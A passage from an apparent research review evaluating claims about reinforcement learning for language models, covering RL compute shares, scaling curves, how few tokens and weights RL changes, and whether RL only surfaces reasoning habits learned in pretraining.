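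xAI said that it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. A chart in the launch video of July 2025 also seemed to show RL compute level with pretraining compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), took this as a sign that xAI had reached parity, and guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite got there. These are an outsider's estimates, and the one for Grok 4 rests on a promotional chart.

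*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, gives a firmer figure for DeepSeek's post-training budget, which was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. The budget covers SFT as well as RL, but DeepSeek also used large-scale RL to train the specialist models that wrote the SFT data. DeepSeek argued that open models did poorly on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. The Allen Institute for AI, which released its open model that same winter, still used most of its GPU-hours for pretraining. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the final RL runs for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model lasted about five days.

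The highest figures are second-hand and concern Cursor, which makes a code editor. The vendor blog Digital Applied reports that Cursor scaled RL 20-fold for its model Composer 1.5, in early 2026, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, released that May, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a launch graphic that attributes about 85% of all compute to Cursor's additional training. That would be more than five times the compute that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used for the base model. Some of the additional training was not RL, since Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes continued pretraining.

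Devoting that much to RL is not necessarily wise, and the best split is easier to study in small models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments with different splits of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Reward hardly changed near the best split, so the exact percentages mean little, but the upward trend was robust. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models a thousand times larger.

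### What more RL compute buys

A large share is worth paying for only if performance keeps rising as RL goes on. Khatri and colleagues measured this in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. Every 100 steps they gave the model 1,000 problems held back from the training set, with 16 tries at each, and recorded the average success rate R. They then fitted R to the compute C spent so far:

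R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R_0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B determines how steeply the score climbs around that point, and Khatri and colleagues treat it as a measure of efficiency. Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61 and a B of about 2. With B = 2, the formula gives the following.

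| Compute as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

A run that has reached four times C_mid has little left to gain from further training with the same setup. But developers can raise the ceiling, A, by changing the model or the recipe. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches, longer rollouts and a larger model also raised it. The larger model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. Other choices, such as how the algorithm normalises advantages, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

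The curve predicted performance well over the range Khatri and colleagues tested. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the next 50,000 followed the prediction closely. For Scout, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Based on three repeats of a shorter run, the uncertainty in the curve's ceiling was about 0.02.

These forecasts extend to only two or three times the RL compute of the runs they were fitted to, while RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. When Khatri and colleagues used small batches, scores on outside tests stalled early even as scores on held-out problems from the training collection kept improving.

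*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) found similar limits. Extrapolation was highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the data as closely as the S-shaped curve did, because most runs end long before the plateau. There is therefore little reason to trust a fitted ceiling until a run has begun to level off.

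Ord was more pessimistic, concluding from OpenAI's charts that scores rise more slowly with RL compute than with inference compute (the compute a model uses while answering). In the plots published with o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, since 10,000 times more RL compute raised the score on a version of the AIME from about 26% to 88%.

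Ord then compared RL with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each new model used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before, and other researchers had estimated that using about 1,000 times more inference compute gives the same gain. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, Ord concluded that matching the gain from one GPT generation would take a million times more RL compute.

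On this view, RL had been cheap to scale only because it started so small. A tenfold increase in RL adds about 9% to the total cost of training when RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when the two cost the same. Ord expected perhaps one more jump from cheap RL, and no more after that.

Ord's rule implies a much larger increase in compute than the ScaleRL curve. In the ScaleRL formula, the gain already made divided by the gain still to come equals (C/C_mid)^B. Going from 20% to 80% of the gain multiplies this ratio by 16, which takes four times the compute if B is 2. B would have to be about 0.3 to match the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's rule. Much of the difference may come from the tests. Khatri and colleagues used problems like those in training and measured progress towards a ceiling of 0.61, whereas Ord looked at absolute scores on a separate exam.

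Better algorithms may explain some of the rest. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI's reply to Ord, noted that ScaleRL's scores climbed more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. Ord had estimated the slopes from a few points on unnumbered axes, so Epoch AI advised treating the 10,000-fold figure with caution.

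Epoch AI accepted that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, which means users pay more each time they run the model. But it estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months.

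RL was still improving models a year after Ord wrote. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes steady gains on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, as cumulative RL cost rose. The larger model's score went from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7. This is evidence against an early plateau in coding, but it does not settle Ord's argument about price, since Ord expected RL to keep working at a growing cost.

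### How little a rollout teaches

LeCun's point about information is easier to check. A reward that says only right or wrong carries at most one bit. The average amount depends on p, the model's chance of success:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the model solves a problem half the time, each rollout yields 1 bit. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, a success yields log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, because it is unexpected, and a failure yields 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.081 bits per rollout, so it takes about 12 rollouts to get one bit.

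GRPO wastes most of the rollouts on such a hard problem, because 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. Problems the model nearly always solves are uninformative too. ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model's success rate on it reaches 90%, and Cursor creates harder tasks as Composer improves during training.

The accuracy reward gave R1-Zero at most one bit per rollout, or 5.3 million bits over 5.3 million rollouts. Its base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each token taught the model one bit, pretraining supplied nearly three million times as much information, and about 100,000 times as much per GPU-hour. Ord similarly estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. LeCun's ranking therefore also holds for language models.

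A few bits can still have a large effect, because the model does not have to learn mathematics from them. Choosing one option out of a million takes only 20 bits. Making a useful habit more common, such as checking each result, can help on thousands of problems. Most of what a model learns in pretraining has no bearing on an AIME question. The small amount of information RL needs to supply may also explain why it can work while adjusting very few of a model's parameters.

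In an October 2025 interview, Karpathy complained that the signal in RL is narrow, comparing RL to sucking supervision through a straw. After a long attempt, the model receives one final score, and the algorithm applies it to every token, including the mistakes in a solution that happened to succeed. The problem grows with the length of the task. Rollouts for MiMo-V2.6 are 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, and a right-or-wrong reward would provide at most one bit of information per rollout.

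Developers have begun to use richer feedback. Xiaomi uses a grader that gives finer-grained signals and accounts for 12.7% of RL compute for the larger model. Cursor gives Composer 2.5 feedback at the point of a mistake. For example, if the model calls a tool that does not exist, Cursor inserts a short reminder of the available tools just before that point and records the model's new token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the reminder. This correction applies to the tokens that caused the error, while the final reward still applies to the whole rollout.

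Two months after that interview, Karpathy credited RL with most of the year's progress. His *2025 LLM Year in Review*, from December, describes SFT and RLHF as short stages and RLVR as one that developers could run for far longer. He wrote that RLVR offered so much capability per dollar that it took over compute originally meant for pretraining, and that models stayed about the same size while their RL runs grew much longer. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* makes a similar claim about OpenAI, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Neither account measures how much each stage contributed, and OpenAI did not disclose o1's base model.

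Karpathy's praise and his complaint are compatible. Even if a model learns little from each rollout, RL can still be the best use of the next dollar if developers have spent little on it so far and it teaches skills that users want. His complaint is also a reason to expect more from RL once developers find better ways to deliver feedback.

### Verdict

The claim was right about the compute used for RLHF and R1-Zero, but wrong as a general description of RL on language models. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of post-training at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Less certain figures for Grok 4 and Composer suggest that post-training cost as much as pretraining or more. LeCun's claim that RL supplies little information per attempt held for right-or-wrong rewards. It is still unclear how much further RL can go before it becomes too expensive, because the leading laboratories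 have not published the curves that would show this.

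## The claim that fine-tuning changes only a few tokens

If a reward carries so little information, training might well leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged. Lin and colleagues argued in December 2023 that this was true of SFT and RLHF, where the few tokens that changed were mostly stylistic. If the same holds for RLVR, RL on mathematics should also change few tokens, and those tokens should have little to do with whether an answer is right.

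### Counting the disagreements

The method starts with a tuned model, such as Meta's Llama-2-chat, which answers a question by always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, Lin and colleagues give the base model the question and everything the tuned model has written so far, then check where the base model ranks the tuned model's next token. They call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

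Over 1,000 prompts, the token chosen by the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat was ranked first by its base model at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. In a reply of 200 tokens, about 16 would fall outside the top three and count as shifted. A comparison of three pairs of models put the share of shifted tokens at 5–7%. Typical shifted tokens were "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot", which open a reply politely, organise it or introduce a refusal. In one reply about dogs, the answer, "Chihuahua", and the facts about the breed's weight and length were at unshifted positions. Differences between the models also became smaller later in the reply.

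If tuning mainly supplies a style, a prompt should be able to supply it instead. Lin and colleagues tested this with a prompt containing general instructions and three example answers written in an assistant's style. On 1,000 varied requests, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF. This is good evidence that the base models already had most of what ordinary chat requires.

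The token count is weaker evidence because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's answer so far, not from its own. At position 150, it has 149 tokens of that answer as context. Agreement there shows that the base model can continue a good answer, which is easier than producing one. The count also weights every position equally, whether the token is part of a polite opening or a digit in a sum.

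A difference in one token can decide whether an answer is correct, as a bakery bill in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* illustrates. The experiment compared Llama-2-chat with a copy of the base model in which only the output layer had been retrained to imitate the chat model. That layer turns the network's internal state into scores for tokens, so retraining it can change the wording but not the computation underneath. Both models correctly calculated that the pastries cost $204, $160 and $330. The chat model then gave the correct total, $694, but the retrained copy gave $894. The original base model also scored 8 higher than 6 for the first digit of the total.

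Retraining the output layer recovered all of the chat models' gains in safety, but on average only 58% of their gains on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 3.7% on GSM8K, the copy with the retrained output layer 14.0%, and the chat model 23.0%. Lin and colleagues' prompt raised the base model's score only to 4.9%. So even in the 2023 chat models, tuning had improved arithmetic in a way that a change of style could not reproduce.

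### Why a few tokens can be enough

Suppose that training changes 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer, raising the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.9, and leaves the other 950 alone. Because token probabilities multiply, the whole answer becomes more probable by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.5)^50 = 1.8^50 ≈ 5.8 × 10^12,

or about 6 trillion. Yet 95% of the positions are exactly as they were. A ranking might not register even the other 5%, because a token with a probability of 0.5 is already the base model's first choice or tied for it.

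Any one exact wording usually remains improbable even after such an increase, but users care about the total probability of all correct answers, which can change just as sharply. If a solution depends on ten decisions that must all go right, raising the chance of each from 50% to 90% raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 35%, even though those decisions may take up only 1% of the tokens.

The same multiplication limits what anyone can conclude from finding a token among the base model's top three choices. If a solution needs 20 particular tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.2, it will produce all 20 about once in 100 trillion tries. There are usually many ways to reach a right answer, so the real odds are better, but only repeated sampling can measure them.

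### The tokens that RLVR changes

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, made the same kind of comparison for RLVR. Their main base model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which they compared with two models that other researchers had trained from it. One was trained with SimpleRL, a recipe that uses GRPO, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets the probability of an unlikely token rise further in one update.

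Instead of ranks, they used a measure that also registers changes in probability. For the base model's distribution p and the trained model's distribution q at a given position, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = ½(p + q).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and at most log 2, or about 0.69. If there are only two possible tokens and the probability of one rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the divergence is about 0.10, which is the threshold Meng and colleagues use for a highly divergent position.

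In answers to AIME 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. So the first half of Lin and colleagues' claim also holds for RLVR, although under DAPO the divergence was noticeable at as many as one position in six.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the changed tokens matter. They had one model write the answer but took the next token from the other model wherever the two diverged enough. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

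| Model writing the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Average swaps per answer | AIME 2024 without swaps | With swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping 38 tokens per answer was enough to triple the base model's score, and swapping 29 was enough to erase SimpleRL's whole gain. The scores changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was responsible. The trained model had to run alongside the base model to choose both where to swap and which tokens to use, but the experiment still shows that the effect of training lay in a small set of choices.

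By eye, those choices look much like Lin and colleagues' list. They include common words, terms used in reasoning and some pieces of equations, while numerals and operators mostly stay the same. Many of the swapped tokens would seem interchangeable to a human reader, but they affect the rest of the answer differently.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had already found a reason. They measured the entropy of each token, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model gives one option all the probability and grows as it spreads the probability more evenly. Of more than a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. The high-entropy tokens were typically words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning can go in different directions,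 while the low-entropy ones were typically word endings and fragments of formulas.

Wang and colleagues then ran RL with updates from only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. This worked about as well as training on all tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, and better for the 32-billion-parameter model, by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80% gave much worse results. The word "however" appears in both studies; it tends to introduce a caution in a chatbot's reply, but in a derivation it may determine whether the model goes back and finds its mistake.

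The base model is already uncertain at most of the positions where the RL-trained model is uncertain. In a 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the positions that ranked among the most uncertain fifth after RL had also ranked there before it, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Some important changes happen at other positions, however. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions.

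RLVR rarely makes a token the first choice if the base model gave it a very low probability. At the highly divergent positions, the trained model's first choice was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices there had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. These rare cases may still matter, since DAPO had more of them and also produced the better model.

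In training on reasoning, the claim that only a few tokens change fits RL better than SFT. SFT on the same 32-billion-parameter model changed many more positions, throughout the answer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise found that an RL-trained version of Qwen3-14B moved tokens by an average of only 0.98 places in the ranking, while SFT moved them much further and changed many that were unrelated to the task. Lin and colleagues had found few shifts after SFT too, but in chat replies from small models.

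### How many weights change

Other researchers looked for the change in the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL. They use "RL" broadly, to include methods that learn from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with only 6–15% after SFT. In R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged, but about 94 billion weights still changed.

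They also repeated two training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The resulting models had almost the same weights as those from the first runs, so training had evidently not needed to update the frozen weights. One of the new models scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8% for its counterpart from the first runs.

Rounding partly explains why so many weights appear unchanged. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is rounded away. RL steps are typically around 0.000003, so a weight of 0.02 would need about 25 steps in the same direction before its stored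 value changed. The signal from RL reaches nearly all the weights, but most of the changes are too small to alter the stored values.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on newer models, using a test suited to the format. They found 36–92% of stored weights unchanged after RL, against 0.6–18.8% after SFT. The lowest RL figures came from a small model trained for more than 3,000 steps. When they raised the learning rate so that each step was large enough to change the stored weights, most of the apparent sparsity vanished.

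Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because SFT changes most weights even in the same number format. Zhu and colleagues also compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In a typical layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. So the pretrained model partly determines which weights RL changes. It does not seem to determine the direction of the change, since *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that two RL-trained models' updates to the same layer are nearly orthogonal.

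The original figure of up to 96% therefore understated how much RL changes a network. Experiments that train almost none of the weights also show that the number of weights changed is a poor guide to how much ability changes.

### How little has to be added

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model and learns a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + AB.

At rank 1, the lowest setting, A is a single column and B a single row, so a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to Zhu and colleagues, *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report by John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab, found that even rank 1 can match ordinary RL. In *Tina* (2025), Wang, Asilis and colleagues used LoRA for RL on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a computing cost of $9. The model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, which was competitive with models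 made by ordinary RL from the same starting point.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that when RL could change any weight, the changes to each matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, which is far from rank 1. This is compatible with the results above, because unrestricted training can produce high-rank changes even when a low-rank change would give the same improvement.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes

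W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions. The matrices P are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which every layer can share. Training 13 of these numbers with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT with 13 numbers reached 83%.

Much of the gain on GSM8K may come from how the model responds to a particular prompt, because the same untrained model scores 88.2% under the set-up of a second experiment. That experiment also included harder tests.

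| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training only 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training the whole model, and training 196 produced 87%. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold a new method of solving equations, so the training must have drawn on abilities already in the network. Morris and colleagues suggest that RL needs so few parameters because the reward separates what helps from what does not, whereas a model trained with SFT has to absorb every detail of the examples.

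Training so few parameters is not always enough. Ordinary RL achieved a larger gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a mathematics model, but training 196 parameters achieved only 29% of that gain, and training 100,352 achieved 80%. On AIME 2024, the model scored 30% with 100,352 trained parameters and 40% when all its weights were trained. Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than Meta's Llama models, possibly because the Qwen models had seen similar problems in pretraining.

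Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so its 26 bytes do not measure the distance from a base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured that distance as the length of the shortest program that must be added to the model for it to reach a target score. To keep the programs short, they used the model itself to compress any prompts or training examples, since text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store.

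With nothing added, their base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Further gains required much larger programs, and one of about 151 kilobytes reached only 78.4%. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the best score obtained from the base model was 58.4%, with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself. After its developers' post-training, the model reached 82.8% with almost nothing added. Some of that improvement may come from GSM8K's training questions, which were part of the post-training data.

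These lengths are only upper limits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also showed that retraining the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so the failure of this retraining to recover all of the chat models' arithmetic does not prove that a lot of information was missing. They saw no reason to limit the term "superficial" to changes in the last layer.

The measure supports the view that base models contain most of what school mathematics requires, but GSM8K is too easy to support the same conclusion about research problems.

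### What changes inside the network

A short program could switch on a method that the network already has, or help it build a new one. To tell which happens, researchers have looked at activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model.

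The researchers first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, based on the model's activations. For each kind, they then found a steering vector, a fixed direction that makes that kind of step more likely when added to the base model's activations. In the final experiment, the base model generated the answer while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where their predictions for the next token differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add, and the base model then generated the token.

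For four models trained from Qwen2.5 base models by RL alone, steering only 5–12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gap between the base and the reasoning model on three mathematics tests. For four models trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers, steering recovered about a tenth of the gap. With the largest RL-trained pair, steering raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. In control tests, recovery fell to 20–28% with a randomly chosen vector from the set, and the model did worse with vectors in random directions than with no steering.

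Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows. This conclusion fits easy problems best. On the harder MATH500, the same steering raised the largest base model from 61.1% to 81.8%, while the reasoning model scored 95.8%. The researchers had also fitted the steering vectors to the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may have carried over some of its skill. For QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT and then RL, steering recovered only about 20% of the gap between the base and reasoning models. R1 also combines SFT and RL, so results from models trained by RL alone may not apply to it.

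Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of its RL training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's correct solutions, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's activations. For one kind of mistake, adding 3 to a number, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training (0.5 is chance). Scores for the other kinds were equally stable. By contrast, a probe trained to tell early versions of the model from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer, but little better than chance at the earlier steps of the solution.

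In this model, RL apparently changed the answers without changing how the network represented mistakes. But accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The comparison also begins at step 200, so it would miss any earlier changes. And a probe can show that information is present in the network, but not whether the model uses it.

The main evidence that training produces something new comes from *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), which studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. A "new" head here is one that matters for a task only after training, since training does not add heads to a network. During SFT on mathematics, many new heads appeared in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and most lasted. During GRPO, a few appeared at a time and many dropped out again, roughly in step with the reward.

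Park and colleagues interpret the GRPO result as a search for better ways to use existing pathways. But in Llama-3.2-1B, which is weaker at mathematics, GRPO activated many more heads, spread across the early and middle layers. The researchers suggest that RL has to make wider changes when the base model starts with weaker skills. If so, the finding that RL only redirects existing skills may partly reflect how often researchers study Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics before RL begins.

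The evidence that the new heads cause better reasoning is weak. When the team switched some of them off in a model trained by SFT on R1's answers, its AIME 2024 score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Doing the same in a larger model of the same kind raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The method finds heads by comparing typical openings of the trained model's answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with those of the untrained model, so it may pick out heads that produce a style of wording rather than better reasoning.

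### Verdict

The claim was partly right. RL on reasoning leaves most token choices nearly unchanged and mostly promotes tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The best evidence comes from models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the stronger of the two RL-trained models in the main comparison had changed more positions. The claim that the changed tokens are mostly stylistic was fair for chatbots but wrong for RLVR, where swapping a few dozen of them was enough to produce or remove the whole improvement. It is still unclear whether RL also creates new mechanisms inside a network, and the answer may depend on how much the base model could already do.

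## The claim that RL only brings out habits learned in pretraining

Studies of weights and activations left it unclear whether RL builds anything new inside a network, but researchers can also study the text that models write. OpenAI said in 2022 that RLHF "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, which suggests a simple account of reasoning models too. On this account, pretraining leaves a model with many ways of tackling a problem, and RL makes the successful ones more common. If so, habits such as self-checking should appear in base models before any RL, and the same RL should help some base models much more than others. A weak or even wrong reward should also work sometimes, because it only has to bring out existing habits.

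### The "aha moment"

The best-known example of self-checking comes from the middle of R1-Zero's training. The model was solving for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring twice and reaching a fourth-degree equation, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start. DeepSeek's template did not tell the model to recheck its work, and *DeepSeek-R1* presents the passage as a sign that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop such strategies.

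DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was rare at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the length limit at about the same time, at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the increase.

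R1-Zero's base model already showed self-reflection before RL began. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 questions from the MATH collection, using R1-Zero's template. One answer contained "Aha! I can use this", and another broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The team counted such cases using a list of telling phrases together with GPT-4o-mini's judgement, and found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they tested. Qwen models tended to write "double-check" and Llama models "think again", presumably because their pretraining text differed.

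The threshold for this count was low, since a question qualified if one of eight answers showed self-reflection. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its correct answers were also much longer, averaging 4,965 characters against the base model's 621 on the same questions. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per answer, the number of those words grew no faster than the length of the answers.

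DeepSeek gives pretraining much of the credit. It pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic text, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, and so, according to DeepSeek, a significant amount of worked reasoning. This allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models have substantial potential for reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. This is close to OpenAI's 2022 claim, although DeepSeek also says that reflection emerged during RL.

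It is less clear that reflection made R1-Zero more accurate. Liu and colleagues took questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. In nearly half of these comparisons, the reflective answers were no more accurate. But a model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is going badly, so the comparison doesn't show that reflection is useless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reflection may also have helped R1-Zero find good solutions during training.

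Some of the growth in answer length may come from the training algorithm. A common version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000. This favours long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, along with another normalisation, a small Qwen model performed about as well and its wrong answers became much shorter. But the division also favours short correct answers, so it cannot easily explain why R1-Zero's correct answers grew eightfold.

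### How much the template matters

We can't tell how much RL improved a model without knowing what the base model could already do, and that depends heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same questions with four different prompts, then trained it with RL using Qwen's own template.

| Model and prompt | MATH500 | Average of five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, R1-Zero's template | 0.0 | 0.0 |
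| Base model, four worked examples | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Base model, Qwen's template | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Base model, question alone | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| After RL, Qwen's template | 80.0 | 51.4 |

RL raised the average score by 24.9 points over the base model with Qwen's template, but by only 13.2 points over the base model's best result. So nearly half of the apparent gain was ability that the template had suppressed. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why it does best without a template.

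In a second experiment, they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with different templates and sets of questions. Its starting score varied widely with the template, but after training on a suitable set of questions it averaged about 40% with every template. With Qwen's template, training on GSM8K's grade-school problems worked best and nearly doubled the model's scores on much harder tests. Those problems can hardly have taught it competition mathematics, so they must mostly have strengthened habits it already had.

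R1-Zero's gain is harder to explain this way. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the tested models to answer a question at all, so its template helped it rather than hindering it.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

In early 2025 many researchers tried to reproduce R1-Zero on small models, and the results depended on the base model. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied these differences with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs search but little mathematical knowledge.

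Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B went through the same 250 steps of RL. Both began with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate.

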